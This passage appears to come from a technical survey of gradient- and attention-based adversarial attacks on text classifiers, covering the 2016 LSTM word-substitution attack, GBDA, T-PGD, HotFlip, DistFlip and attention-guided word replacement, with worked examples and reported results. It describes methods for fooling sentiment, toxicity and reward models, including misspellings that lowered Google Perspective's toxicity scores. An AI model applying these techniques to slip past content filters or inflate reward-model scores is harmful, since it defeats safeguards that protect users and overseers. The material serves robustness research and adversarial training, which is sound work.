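3. For every word in the dictionary, subtract its embedding from that of the current word and take the signs of the result.
4. Insert the dictionary word whose signs agree best with those of the Jacobian.
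5. Repeat with other words until the label changes.

If $x^*[i]$ is the embedding of the current word, $D$ the dictionary and $y$ the predicted class, the new word is

$$\arg\min_{z \in D} \big\| \mathrm{sgn}(x^*[i] - z) - \mathrm{sgn}(J_f(x)[i,y]) \big\|$$

The order of the subtraction matters because the attacker wants $z$ to be below $x^*[i]$ in the coordinates where the Jacobian is positive. Lowering those coordinates reduces the score of the predicted class.

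Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, and the LSTM classified a review as negative. The current word is "dull", at (0.2, 0.5), and the Jacobian for the negative class is (0.8, −0.3). Its signs are (+, −), so the attacker wants a word with a lower first coordinate and a higher second one. The last column of the table estimates the change in the negative score by multiplying the Jacobian by the new word's embedding minus the embedding of "dull".

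| Candidate | Embedding | Signs of "dull" minus candidate | Signs that agree | Estimated change in negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | (0.6, 0.4) | (−, +) | 0 | +0.35 |
| odd | (0.1, 0.3) | (+, +) | 1 | −0.02 |
| quiet | (0.0, 0.8) | (+, −) | 2 | −0.25 |
| superb | (−0.9, 1.4) | (+, −) | 2 | −1.15 |

A fast gradient sign step of 0.1 against the negative class would end at (0.1, 0.6). No word has that embedding, and the nearest word is still "dull". The sign rule always selects a real word, but it doesn't take distance into account. It ranks "quiet" and "superb" equally, although the estimated effect of "superb" is more than four times as large. The rule also allows "superb" to replace "dull", which reverses the review's meaning.

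With 128 coordinates there are $2^{128}$ possible sign patterns and only about 10,000 words, so even the best word will usually fail to match the Jacobian's signs on many coordinates. The attack compensates by changing several words. The printed algorithm doesn't specify how to pick the word to replace. It also uses the Jacobian of the original review throughout, even though each replacement can change how the remaining words affect the output.

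### Nine changed words per review

The victim's dictionary had 10,000 words that were common in the reviews, plus one entry for all other words. The LSTM processed the embeddings one by one, a pooling layer averaged its outputs over the review, and a final layer turned the average into two probabilities. Papernot and colleagues trained it on a little over 2,000 reviews and kept 500 for testing.

The attack made the LSTM misclassify all 2,000 training reviews, which it had classified correctly before the attack. The attack changed an average of 9.18 words per review, or about one in eight, since the reviews averaged 71.06 words.

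The LSTM's accuracy on the test reviews was only 78.21%, so it had fitted its training reviews much more closely than film reviews in general. New reviews might have needed fewer changes, since networks tend to be more confident about their training data, but Papernot and colleagues report no attack on reviews the network had not seen.

A bigger limitation is that the algorithm doesn't check whether the new text is grammatical or means the same thing. In the paper's example, the review "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" becomes positive when "Excellent" replaces "I". A reader would still read it as negative. But Papernot and colleagues note that the algorithm inserts strongly positive words, and nine of those could change what a 71-word review says. They didn't have human readers check the results, and they left grammar and meaning to future work. The attack resembles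 a good word attack, except that it also deletes the words it replaces.

Attacks designed to preserve meaning are less effective. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) tests GAversary, an attack that considers word similarity, on an LSTM with 91.63% accuracy. It changed 12.74% of the words, nearly the same share as in 2016, but accuracy only fell to 62.08%. The attacks and victims also differ in other ways, so the 2016 attack's lack of meaning constraints probably explains only part of the difference in results.

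### The same steps on a word-count classifier

Steps 2 and 3 of the algorithm fail on a logistic regression over word counts because the classifier has no word embeddings. Step 2 differentiates with respect to an embedding, and step 3 compares embeddings in a dictionary. Unfolding is unnecessary because the classifier has no loop.

The 2016 algorithm can't be used on a linear word-count classifier, but such a classifier is easier to attack. The attacker can still use the word weights as gradients, as in the 2004 attack by Dalvi and colleagues. Adding one more occurrence of a word is always a valid change, so the attacker can't end up with a vector that matches no word. The gradient also stays accurate as the changes get larger.

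Some classifiers ignore word order and still have embeddings. Suppose one removed the LSTM layer from the 2016 victim, so that it only averaged the embeddings and applied a linear layer to the average. For a text of $n$ words, with embedding $e_j$ for word $j$ and output weights $u$, the score would be

$$s = b + u \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j e_j = b + \sum_j (u \cdot e_j)\,\frac{x_j}{n}$$

This is a bag-of-words classifier in the sense that it uses only word frequencies. It is linear in them, and the weight of word $j$ is $u \cdot e_j$. The 2016 algorithm would still run on it, because it has embeddings and a Jacobian, which is $u/n$ at every position. The algorithm therefore depends on how the victim represents words, but the victim need not process them in order.

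### Later ways back from embeddings to words

Later attacks tried other ways to turn a perturbed embedding into a word, such as rounding to the nearest word. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) criticises a 2018 attack by Gong and colleagues for doing this to every token, which produced "word-salad outputs". *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization* (2018) judged attacks that take gradients at the embedding layer to be efficient but to have a poor success rate.

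*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) instead restricted the perturbation from the start, so that each word's embedding could move only in the directions of its neighbours in the embedding space. An attacker could then find the word with the largest perturbation and replace it with the neighbour in that direction. In one example, changing "this" to "that" turned a negative prediction positive. HotFlip, which came out a few months earlier, uses the gradient to score swaps between real characters or words directly, without first computing a perturbed embedding.

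Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, developed a white-box attack called GBDA that optimises probabilities. It gives each position $i$ in the text a probability $\pi_{ij}$ for every token $j$ in the vocabulary, and feeds the victim a weighted average of its own embeddings:

$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_j \pi_{ij}\, e(j)$$

At first almost all the probability is on the original token. Over 100 rounds, gradient descent shifts it towards tokens that make the victim err, with penalties for text that is not fluent or that differs too much in meaning. Random noise keeps the averages close to single tokens in these rounds, so that the victim's response to them better predicts its response to real text. The attacker then draws real tokens from the final probabilities, up to 100 times, until a text fools the victim.

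GBDA cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.5% on news topics and from 93.0% to 1.8% on film reviews. But some of its successes are doubtful. In one example, BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The attack changed "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration" to "There is varying assigned value", and BERT switched from contradiction to entailment, as a careful reader might also have done.

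One could try the same optimisation on a linear word-count classifier by allowing fractional counts. The gradient for each word's count would then be that word's fixed weight, so apart from the penalties, the optimisation would only recover those weights.

In *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that choosing a word after one large step relies too much on the gradient at the starting point. Their attack, T-PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. After each step, the part of BERT that predicts blanked-out words turns the network's internal vectors back into text. If the text is new and similar enough to the original, the attacker tries it on the victim. If the attempt fails, the search continues from the perturbed embeddings, so several steps that are each too small to change a word can change one together.

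On short film reviews, T-PGD succeeded against BERT 97.00% of the time. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with random noise of the same size, the attack succeeded 47.48% of the time. The gradient helped a lot, but repeated tries and BERT's word predictions evidently accounted for much of the success. Human judges correctly labeled 92% of the sampled original sentences and 68% of the sampled altered ones, so many of the altered sentences had probably lost their meaning or become unclear.

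T-PGD takes its embeddings and gradients from a BERT model the attacker trained and needs only labels from the victim, so an attacker could also use it on a word-count classifier. But Yuan and colleagues tested it only on pretrained transformers, and they consider its effect on other models unknown.

An attacker can also search an embedding space without gradients. The method in *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) replaces a word with several of its neighbours, measures how the victim's output changes each time, and combines the results to estimate the best direction. It then moves the word's embedding in that direction and substitutes the nearest word. The attacker can supply the embeddings, so the victim could be a word-count classifier that gives confidence scores.

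Recent work on classifiers often uses only part of the 2016 approach. *Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) attacks a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of tweets. It uses the model's gradients to rank words by importance, but replaces them with synonyms from outside embeddings, much as TextFooler does. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) computes Jacobians for FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text, using averages of embeddings weighted by probability, as in GBDA. It gives the original token about 99.994% of the probability and studies the model's sensitivity around that point, but does not generate adversarial texts.

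The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) covers an attack by Qiu and colleagues that perturbs embeddings with a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise. The attackers train the diffusion model together with a substitute classifier and assume the victim has a similar architecture. The survey found hardly any later work on diffusion attacks against text classifiers, because most attention had moved to getting chatbots to break their rules.

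## HotFlip: using gradients to choose a character or word swap

The 2016 attack on an LSTM used only the signs of the gradient to pick replacement words. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) also used the gradient's size. Their attack estimates how much each possible swap would raise the victim's loss and picks the swap with the highest estimate. They describe it as a white-box attack on differentiable text classifiers, meaning those whose output has a gradient with respect to the input. Most neural classifiers qualify, and so does logistic regression on word counts.

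### The estimated effect of one swap

HotFlip starts from one-hot vectors. If the alphabet had only the characters a, b and c, the one-hot vector of "a" would be (1, 0, 0) and that of "b" would be (0, 1, 0). Swapping "a" for "b" subtracts 1 from the first entry and adds 1 to the second, so the swap itself is the vector (−1, +1, 0). Multiplying this vector by the gradient of the loss $J$ gives the estimated change in loss from the swap at position $i$:

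$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

Suppose the gradient at some position is (0.2, 0.9, −0.4). Replacing "a" with "b" should then raise the loss by 0.7, and replacing it with "c" should lower it by 0.6.

The attacker gets the gradient for every character at every position from one forward and one backward pass. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible swaps, and measuring the loss for each would take a separate forward pass.

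In a neural victim, the one-hot vector selects a row from the embedding table. By the chain rule, the entry of the gradient for "b" is the embedding $e_b$ multiplied by $g_i$, the gradient at the embedding in position $i$. The estimate can therefore also take the form

$$\Delta J \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot g_i$$

The "dull" example in the last section used the same calculation to estimate how much each candidate would change the negative score. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) still uses the calculation, applying it to a model's written reasoning to find the token replacements that would most harm another model trained on that text.

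The gradient's estimate of a swap's effect can be wrong because a swap is a large step. *White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with HotFlip+, a variant that uses the gradient to shortlist swaps and then measures their real effect. HotFlip+ needed an average of 3.2 character swaps to fool a toxicity classifier, compared with 4.5 for ordinary HotFlip with a wide search, but it was nearly three times slower. *SilentRetrieval* (2026), an attack on systems that retrieve documents for a language model, similarly keeps ten candidates per position and scores the resulting texts exactly.

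### Searching for several swaps

One swap is often not enough, and the best pair of swaps may not include the best single one. HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at once:

1. Estimate the effect of every swap on the original text and keep the best few, for example ten.
2. Apply each of them, which gives ten altered texts, and compute a new gradient for each.
3. Extend each text by another swap, add up the estimates along the way, and again keep the best ten.
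4. Continue until the victim errs or the attacker has used up the permitted number of changes.

After $r$ changes, the total is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{r} \Delta J_k$$

where $\Delta J_k$ is the estimated effect of change number $k$, based on the gradient of the text that already contains the earlier changes. Unlike the 2016 algorithm, HotFlip thus recomputes the gradient as the text changes, which costs roughly one forward and one backward pass per kept text and step. Five steps with ten texts take about 50 of each, whereas measuring every swap in the 200-character example would take around 700,000 forward passes.

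HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as chains of swaps. To turn "cat" into "cart", the attacker replaces the third character, "t", with "r", and the empty position after it with "t". A longer chain would tend to get a larger estimate because it changes more entries, so HotFlip divides the estimate by $\sqrt{2N}$, where $N$ is the number of swaps in the chain.

### Results on a character-level and a word-level network

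Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a character-level news classifier. Its convolutional filters turn the characters of each word into a vector, and a two-layer LSTM processes these vectors in order. They trained it on 120,000 articles from AG's News and tested it on 7,600, in four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology.

The attack could change up to 10% of an article's characters, but only if the altered word was not in the vocabulary. On a tenth of the test set, more than 90% of attacks made the classifier choose a wrong class with at least 90% confidence. When 50% confidence was enough, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. About four in five edits were swaps, and the rest were mostly deletions. A greedy search, which follows only the best option at each step, did worse, especially when the errors had to be confident. A black-box attack that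 tried random character changes also succeeded less often.

Changing one letter was sometimes enough to change the classifier's prediction. In a report about the 100th birthday of the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the classifier from 57% confidence in world news to 95% confidence in science and technology. Such changes affected people much less. Crowd workers had a median accuracy of 87.49% on unaltered articles and 85.71% on altered ones.

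Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the classifier's errors to how it builds word vectors. A word-level model treats every misspelling as the same unknown word, but this network computes a separate vector for each one, which can end up near the wrong word's vector. The nearest neighbour of "loral", an altered "local", was "moral". On a word-count classifier, the same typo would only remove the weight of "local" from the sum. That can still change the label, but the typo can't add another word's weight.

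HotFlip was also tested on a word-level CNN that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Swapping a word can easily reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a swap was allowed only if the two words had similar embeddings (a cosine similarity above 0.8) and the same part of speech. Stop words could not be replaced, and a word could not be swapped for another form of itself. One or two swaps produced 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences that the CNN had classified correctly. For example, a negative review called "enigma" a good name for an obtuse film, and replacing "good" with "terrific" made the CNN classify it as positive.

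This low figure is probably due more to the strict constraints than to the gradients. GBDA, which penalised changes in meaning rather than forbidding them, fooled BERT on nearly all film reviews, though it also attacked a different model and used different data.

### The formula on logistic regression

A bag-of-words classifier can also take one-hot vectors as its input. Let $o_{ij}$ be 1 if word $j$ is at position $i$ and 0 otherwise. The count of word $j$ is then the sum of $o_{ij}$ over all positions, and the score of a logistic regression is

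$$s = c + \sum_i \sum_j w_j\, o_{ij}$$

where $c$ is the constant, or bias. The gradient for word $j$ is $w_j$ at every position, so HotFlip's estimate for replacing word $a$ with word $b$ is

$$\Delta s = w_b - w_a$$

Here the estimate is exact, because the score is a sum and the swap takes out one term and puts in another.

Suppose the bias is −0.5, "great" has a weight of 1.5, "fine" has a weight of 0.3, and the other words in the review have a weight of 0. The score is −0.5 + 1.5 = 1.0, so the classifier labels the review positive. The formula predicts that replacing "great" with "fine" changes the score by 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.2. The new score is −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, exactly as predicted, and the label becomes negative.

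HotFlip normally works with the loss, which is a curved function of the score, so the gradient only estimates how much a swap will change it. In this example the gradient predicts an increase of 0.323, but the loss rises by 0.485, from 0.313 to 0.798. The attacker still picks the right swap, because for a positive review a lower score always means a higher loss. The attacker also doesn't need beam search, because a swap at one position doesn't alter the effect of a swap at another. The attacker can find the best replacement for each word and start with those that lower the score the most.

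Gradient attacks on linear classifiers are older than HotFlip. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting about 100 keywords in the file's structure. These counts are effectively a bag of words. For features that take only whole-number values, they proposed moving to the neighbouring point whose change best matches the gradient, which is close to what HotFlip does with characters.

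In their experiment, the attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removing content can break the file. A linear support vector machine missed nearly all the malicious files after 5 to 10 additions. Because its gradient is the same everywhere, the attack kept adding the same keyword until that keyword reached the limit of 100, then moved on to the next best. The neural networks were much harder to evade this way because their output was almost flat for many malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped early. The attack worked better against the neural networks when it also steered files towards the features of legitimate ones.

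Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and noted that it is exact for logistic regression. It raised the error rate of a logistic regression on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. They remarked that linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which researchers often saw as a flaw of deep networks. Their result doesn't carry over directly to text, because the image attack adds up small changes to hundreds of pixels, while a text attack makes a few large changes. The text attack therefore depends more on whether some words have extreme weights.

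### Where the word-count formula stops being exact

Many word-count classifiers adjust the counts before weighting them, and the formula no longer holds for some adjustments. Dividing each count by the number of words in the text, $n$, only rescales the formula, because a swap doesn't change $n$. The change in score is then $(w_b - w_a)/n$.

TF-IDF features are different if the classifier also scales each text's vector to length one, because one swap can then change the scaling of all the other words. Suppose a review consists of "great thriller", and the rarity factors are 3 for "great" and "fine" and 4 for "thriller". The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so "great" has the value 3/5 = 0.6 after scaling. With the same weights as before and a weight of zero for "thriller", the score is −0.5 + 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. The gradient predicts that replacing "great" with "fine" will change the score by −0.396,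 which would leave it positive at 0.004. The actual score after the swap is −0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.32.

Other classifiers record only whether a word occurs. If "great" appears twice in a review, replacing one of them leaves its feature unchanged and adds the weight of "fine". In the original example, the score would rise from 1.0 to 1.3, although the formula predicts a fall to −0.2. The attacker has to replace both to remove the weight of "great". If "fine" is already in the review, another "fine" adds nothing.

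If a classifier counts pairs of words, the change in score from a swap depends on the neighbouring words. Replacing "great" in "a great film" also removes the pairs "a great" and "great film" and creates two new ones. The change in score is still an exact sum of weights, but the sum has more terms.

None of this protects a word-count classifier much from a white-box attacker. When subtracting two weights isn't reliable, the attacker can compute the new score for each promising swap instead.

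### Gradients without an embedding table

Roth and colleagues list attention, dense embeddings and gradients as components that some attacks require. Of these, logistic regression on word counts has only gradients. Whether HotFlip can attack it depends partly on whether "HotFlip" means the formula or a particular program.

The HotFlip swap in TextAttack requires a victim model with a matrix of word embeddings and a function that converts token numbers back into words. TextAttack's gradient code raises an error if the model has no method for returning its input embeddings. TextAttack therefore can't run its HotFlip recipe on an ordinary scikit-learn classifier, even though it has a wrapper for one. A user could probably get around this by rewriting a logistic regression classifier as a small network in which each word's embedding is a single number, its weight. Its predictions would stay the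 same.

### Models without useful gradients

HotFlip's formula can't help attack a decision tree on word counts, which is a bag-of-words classifier. The tree might first test whether "great" occurs at least once, then whether "not" does, and so on until it reaches a leaf with a fixed value. Its output jumps when a count crosses a threshold and is constant everywhere else, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The formula therefore gives zero for every swap, including those that would change the label.

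*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) lists logistic regression and neural networks as differentiable, and decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines as non-differentiable. Papernot and colleagues seem to use "differentiable" more strictly than Biggio and colleagues, who took gradients of a support vector machine's score.

Attackers can still fool trees by measuring the effects of changes instead of estimating them. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) presents two attacks on models that add up the outputs of many trees. The faster one finds the single feature change that moves the score furthest, makes that change, and repeats until the label flips. It follows each tree's branches to find which leaves the one-feature changes lead to, so it doesn't have to run the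 whole model for each candidate. The slower attack finds the smallest change that flips the label. It represents the trees as linear constraints on yes-or-no variables and uses a standard solver. This problem is NP-complete in the worst case, but the solver worked on ordinary tree models.

The two tree models misclassified 0.25% and 0.20% of images of handwritten 2s and 6s, compared with 1.5% for logistic regression, but they were the easiest of seven models to fool by every measure of the size of the change. The ranking may be different for text, but the experiment shows that a model without gradients can still be fragile. Kantchelian and colleagues also found that a logistic regression with a few large weights was easier to fool than one with more evenly spread weights, as the extreme weights in the maximum entropy spam filter would suggest. Later attacks, such as those that *Faster Repeated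 Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) aims to speed up, also exploit the structure of the trees.

### A network trained to imitate HotFlip

An attacker can also avoid using the victim's gradients by learning from an attack on another model. Gil and colleagues trained a neural network, DistFlip, to predict which swap HotFlip would make. DistFlip needs no gradients when it attacks, and it never needs access to the victim model.

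They first trained their own toxicity classifier on 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions. They then ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments until the classifier gave each one less than a 15% probability of being toxic. Each step of each attack became a training example that paired the text before the swap with the swap's position and new character. This produced between 46,000 and 64,000 examples, depending on the search settings. DistFlip reads the text with an LSTM and predicts both the position and the new character. To make more swaps, the attacker feeds the altered text back in.

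The best version of DistFlip needed an average of 5.05 swaps per comment against the classifier that HotFlip had been used on. HotFlip needed 4.6 with a beam of five and 4.5 with a beam of ten, but took 19 and 39 times as long as DistFlip. Random swapping needed 56.0, so DistFlip's network had clearly learned something about where to make swaps. Comments full of repeated profanities raised the averages. For the other 85% of comments, DistFlip needed 1.88 swaps.

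Gil and colleagues then attacked Google's Perspective API, which rates how toxic a comment is using a model that is not public. They altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer classified them as toxic, averaging five swaps each, and submitted them to the service. The average toxicity score fell from 0.9 to 0.67. Of the comments, 42% no longer scored above 0.7, the threshold for "toxic", though some of these only fell into the "uncertain" range. Changing "die" to "dke" in one comment reduced its score from 0.82 to 0.32. Human annotators still rated 87.6% of altered toxic comments as toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered ones, though the altered comments they rated came from a different version of DistFlip.

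It is less clear how much of the success against Perspective came from imitating HotFlip. The experiment did not compare DistFlip with random misspellings of the same offensive words, and Hosseini and colleagues had already shown in 2017 that adding dots or spaces inside words could drastically change Perspective's scores. In any case, DistFlip outputs ordinary text, so an attacker could also submit that text to a word-count classifier, where a misspelled insult would usually carry no weight.

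### HotFlip in adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers generate attacks while training a model and teach it to answer them correctly. HotFlip is fast enough for this because it can estimate the effects of all swaps at once. Ebrahimi and colleagues made it faster by computing one gradient per article and applying the best swaps together, changing up to 20% of the characters. They compared the result with ordinary training and with adversarial training that used either noise added to the character embeddings or random character changes.

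| Training | Errors on unaltered articles | HotFlip's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Noise on embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| HotFlip swaps | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip swaps helped the most and also reduced errors on unaltered text, but the attack still succeeded more than two thirds of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to using a quick attack in training and a stronger beam search in the test.

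Such training can also help word-count classifiers, and it doesn't require gradients. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016) attacked naive Bayes, logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network by greedily changing one feature at a time. All four used the same 2,000 yes-or-no word features from the Enron emails. Retraining on the altered emails made each classifier substantially harder to evade.

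HotFlip is still used on much newer models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) applies it to models that score texts instead of classifying them. A retriever searches a collection for passages relevant to a query, a reranker puts the retrieved passages in order, and a reward model rates a language model's answers, often to guide its training. The attacker edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, or a rejected answer until it outscores the preferred one. The edits don't have to preserve meaning, and HotFlip's edits usually produced nonsense.

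The attacks could take up to 512 steps and test 256 candidates at each step. The table gives the success rates against models without adversarial training, with the average number of steps in parentheses. A failed attack counts as 512 steps.

| Victim | HotFlip swaps | Swaps suggested by a language model | Typos and simple word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 100% (16.2) | 100% (33.9) | 99.7% (62.7) |
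| Reranker | 97.9% (61.8) | 93.8% (87.6) | 94.2% (122) |
| Reward model | 95.3% (93.8) | 99.3% (48.6) | 93.3% (97.9) |

HotFlip was the fastest attack on the retriever and the reranker, but on the reward model it took nearly twice as many steps as swaps suggested by a language model, which need only the victim's scores. The attacks that don't use gradients succeeded more than 93% of the time on all three models. The rates are this high partly because the budget was very large, and Tamber and colleagues consider the number of steps more informative.

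Training on HotFlip swaps increased the average number of steps HotFlip needed from 61.8 to 178 for the reranker and from 93.8 to 258 for the reward model, but only from 16.2 to 18.4 for the retriever. This training did little against a different attack, which inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the score goes up. Against the reranker, 21.1% of these insertions succeeded before HotFlip training and 21.8% after. Training on inserted sentences reduced this rate to 0.2%, but made the reranker slightly more vulnerable to HotFlip.

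Tamber and colleagues therefore combined HotFlip swaps with simple edits, inserted sentences and noise on the embeddings. They used the resulting reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter language model. In one comparison with a language model trained using an ordinary reward model, a judge model rated the new model's answers better 46.5% of the time and the other model's answers better 42.5% of the time. They didn't test HotFlip training on its own in this experiment, so we don't know how much it contributed to this small improvement.

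## Attacks that use attention weights to decide which words to change

HotFlip uses gradients to choose its edits. If the victim has attention, an attacker can read the attention weights instead, which takes one forward pass and no gradient. In a recurrent classifier with an attention layer, each word $i$ has a hidden state $h_i$, and the classifier bases its decision on a weighted average of these states:

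$$h = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

The attention weights $\alpha_i$ are positive and add up to 1. The attacker changes the words with the largest weights, assuming these matter most to the decision. Some attackers take the weights from their own model, so their attacks can also be used against victim models without attention.

### Removing the evidence from a film plot

Blohm, Jagfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, take the attention weights from the model they attack. The models they attack use Wikipedia plot summaries to answer multiple-choice questions about films. The questions come from MovieQA, a dataset of 14,944 questions about 408 films, with five candidate answers per question. The models compute attention weights for words and for whole sentences, then combine the results with a CNN in one version and an LSTM in the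 other. Voting across nine models of each kind gave a validation accuracy of 82.58% for the CNNs and 84.37% for the LSTMs.

The word-level attack finds the plot sentence with the most attention when the model evaluates the correct answer, then replaces that sentence's $k$ most-attended words with random words from the dataset's vocabulary. Replacing one word lowered accuracy a lot, and with ten or more replacements, average accuracy fell to about 30%. Another attack deletes the whole sentence. This reduced the voting models' accuracy to 32.07% for the CNNs and 32.17% for the LSTMs, compared with 20% for random guessing.

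These attacks often remove the information a reader would need, so they don't produce adversarial examples in the usual sense. Human annotators had marked the sentences necessary to answer each question, and the models gave the most attention to a marked sentence for about 71% of questions. One of the paper's authors tried 20 questions without the sentence that contained the answer and got only 55% right. The experiment is better evidence that attention located the relevant sentence than that the models were easy to fool.

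Blohm and colleagues also tried attacks that don't use attention. One replaced common words in the questions with synonyms, using 51 rules they wrote, and lowered the voting models' accuracy by less than one percentage point. The most damaging of all their attacks added a ten-word string to the end of the plot, using the victim model's confidence scores to pick the words from the question, the wrong answers and a list of common words. On 200 questions, average accuracy fell from 76.87% to 13.61% for the CNNs and from 81.11% to 23.22% for the LSTMs. The plot still contained the answer, so this attack comes closer to the usual definition of an adversarial attack than the attention-based ones.

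### Changing one word in an LSTM's or BERT's input

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, compared attention with other ways of choosing the one word that each attack could replace. The attacks targeted an LSTM with an attention layer (90.7% accurate on Yelp reviews), BERT (93.7%), and a smaller three-layer BERT without pretraining (87.3%). They used 100 reviews that all three models had classified correctly.

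An LSTM with one attention layer gives each word a single weight. BERT has many layers, each with 12 sets of weights called heads, so the attacker has to decide which to use. Hsieh and colleagues averaged the heads of the first layer. They picked the word with the highest or the lowest attention and tried replacements from the vocabulary until the model gave a wrong answer. For comparison, a greedy attack blanked out each word in turn and picked the one whose removal changed the output most. A third attack went through the words in order and tried only synonyms. The table gives success rates on sentiment and on entailment between two sentences.

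| How the attack chooses the word | LSTM, sentiment | BERT, sentiment | BERT without pretraining, sentiment | LSTM, entailment | BERT, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest attention | 16% | 11% | 32% | 57% | 53% |
| Highest attention | 62% | 17% | 35% | 78% | 54% |
| Greatest effect when blanked out | 79% | 52% | 53% | 95% | 75% |
| Each word in turn, synonyms only | 27% | 6% | 15% | 63% | 56% |

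Attention helped identify which words to change to fool the LSTM, though not as well as measuring the effect of each word. It barely helped with BERT. On sentiment, changing the highest-attention word succeeded only six percentage points more often than changing the lowest-attention word, and on entailment the difference was one point. Using attention from the last layer instead of the first was even worse, with a success rate below 10%.

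Hsieh and colleagues also report that replacing a random word succeeded about 1% of the time on the sentiment task. This attack isn't a fair baseline for the attention attacks, because it tries only one replacement while they can try the whole vocabulary. The lowest-attention row is a more informative baseline.

One of the paper's examples shows that attention and measured effect can differ. In "I truly enjoyed my visit here", the LSTM gave "enjoyed" a weight of 0.528 and "my" a weight of 0.130. The greedy attack nevertheless replaced "my" with "cello", and the LSTM's prediction switched from positive to negative.

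Hsieh and colleagues conclude that models built on self-attention, in which the words of a text attend to one another, are more robust than recurrent ones. The results of the greedy attack support this, since that attack doesn't depend on how informative the victim's attention is. Even without pretraining, BERT resisted the greedy attack better than the LSTM did, though it was less accurate, so here too higher accuracy didn't mean greater resistance. But the lowest-attention attack succeeded twice as often against the BERT without pretraining as against the LSTM. The LSTM also had an attention layer, so the experiment doesn't compare victims with and without attention.

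The altered texts were also poor. In a version of the greedy attack that tried to preserve meaning, human raters gave the original label to 68.8% of the texts that fooled BERT and to only 52.1% of those that fooled the LSTM. With two possible labels, random guessing would match the original label about 50% of the time.

### How a changed word spreads through a network

The paper offers a mathematical reason for BERT's advantage. In a self-attention layer, the score that determines how much word $j$ contributes to the new vector of word $i$ is

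$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W^Q (W^K)^\top x_j$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the words' current vectors and $W^Q$ and $W^K$ are learned matrices. Suppose the attacker changes word $m$, which moves its vector by $\Delta$. For every other word $i$, only one score changes, and the change is $x_i^\top W^Q (W^K)^\top \Delta$. This is large only if $x_i$ points in roughly the same direction as the fixed vector $W^Q (W^K)^\top \Delta$, or in the opposite one. If the words' vectors point in many different directions, most of them will be nearly perpendicular to it.

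For vectors of length 1 spread evenly over all directions in $d$ dimensions, Hsieh and colleagues derive the bound

$$\mathbb{E}\,|s'_{im} - s_{im}| \le \frac{C\delta}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $s'_{im}$ is the new score, $\delta$ is the largest allowed length of $\Delta$, and $C$ depends on the size of the two matrices. If $C$ and $\delta$ are both 1 and there are 400 dimensions, the average change is at most 0.05. In a recurrent network, by contrast, each hidden state is computed from the previous one, so changing a word alters every state after it.

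The argument covers only the attention scores in one layer with one head. Real word vectors aren't spread evenly, swapping a word changes its vector by a large amount, and Hsieh and colleagues observed the change spreading to the whole text in later layers. Their measurements still agree with the argument. After a successful greedy attack, the internal vectors had changed by 83% of their original length in the LSTM and 56% in BERT.

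The bound doesn't cover direct changes to the scores. Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024) made such changes in *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention* by masking selected entries in the attention matrices of pretrained transformers. They report that changing 1% of the attention gave a 98% success rate. This attack leaves the text unchanged and requires control over the victim's attention computation, so it doesn't work on a classifier without attention or for someone who can only submit text.

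### Whether high attention marks the words that matter

According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), attention-based attacks rely on a belief that the words with the highest or lowest attention are important to the prediction. Researchers who wanted to use attention to explain classifiers disputed this belief in 2019.

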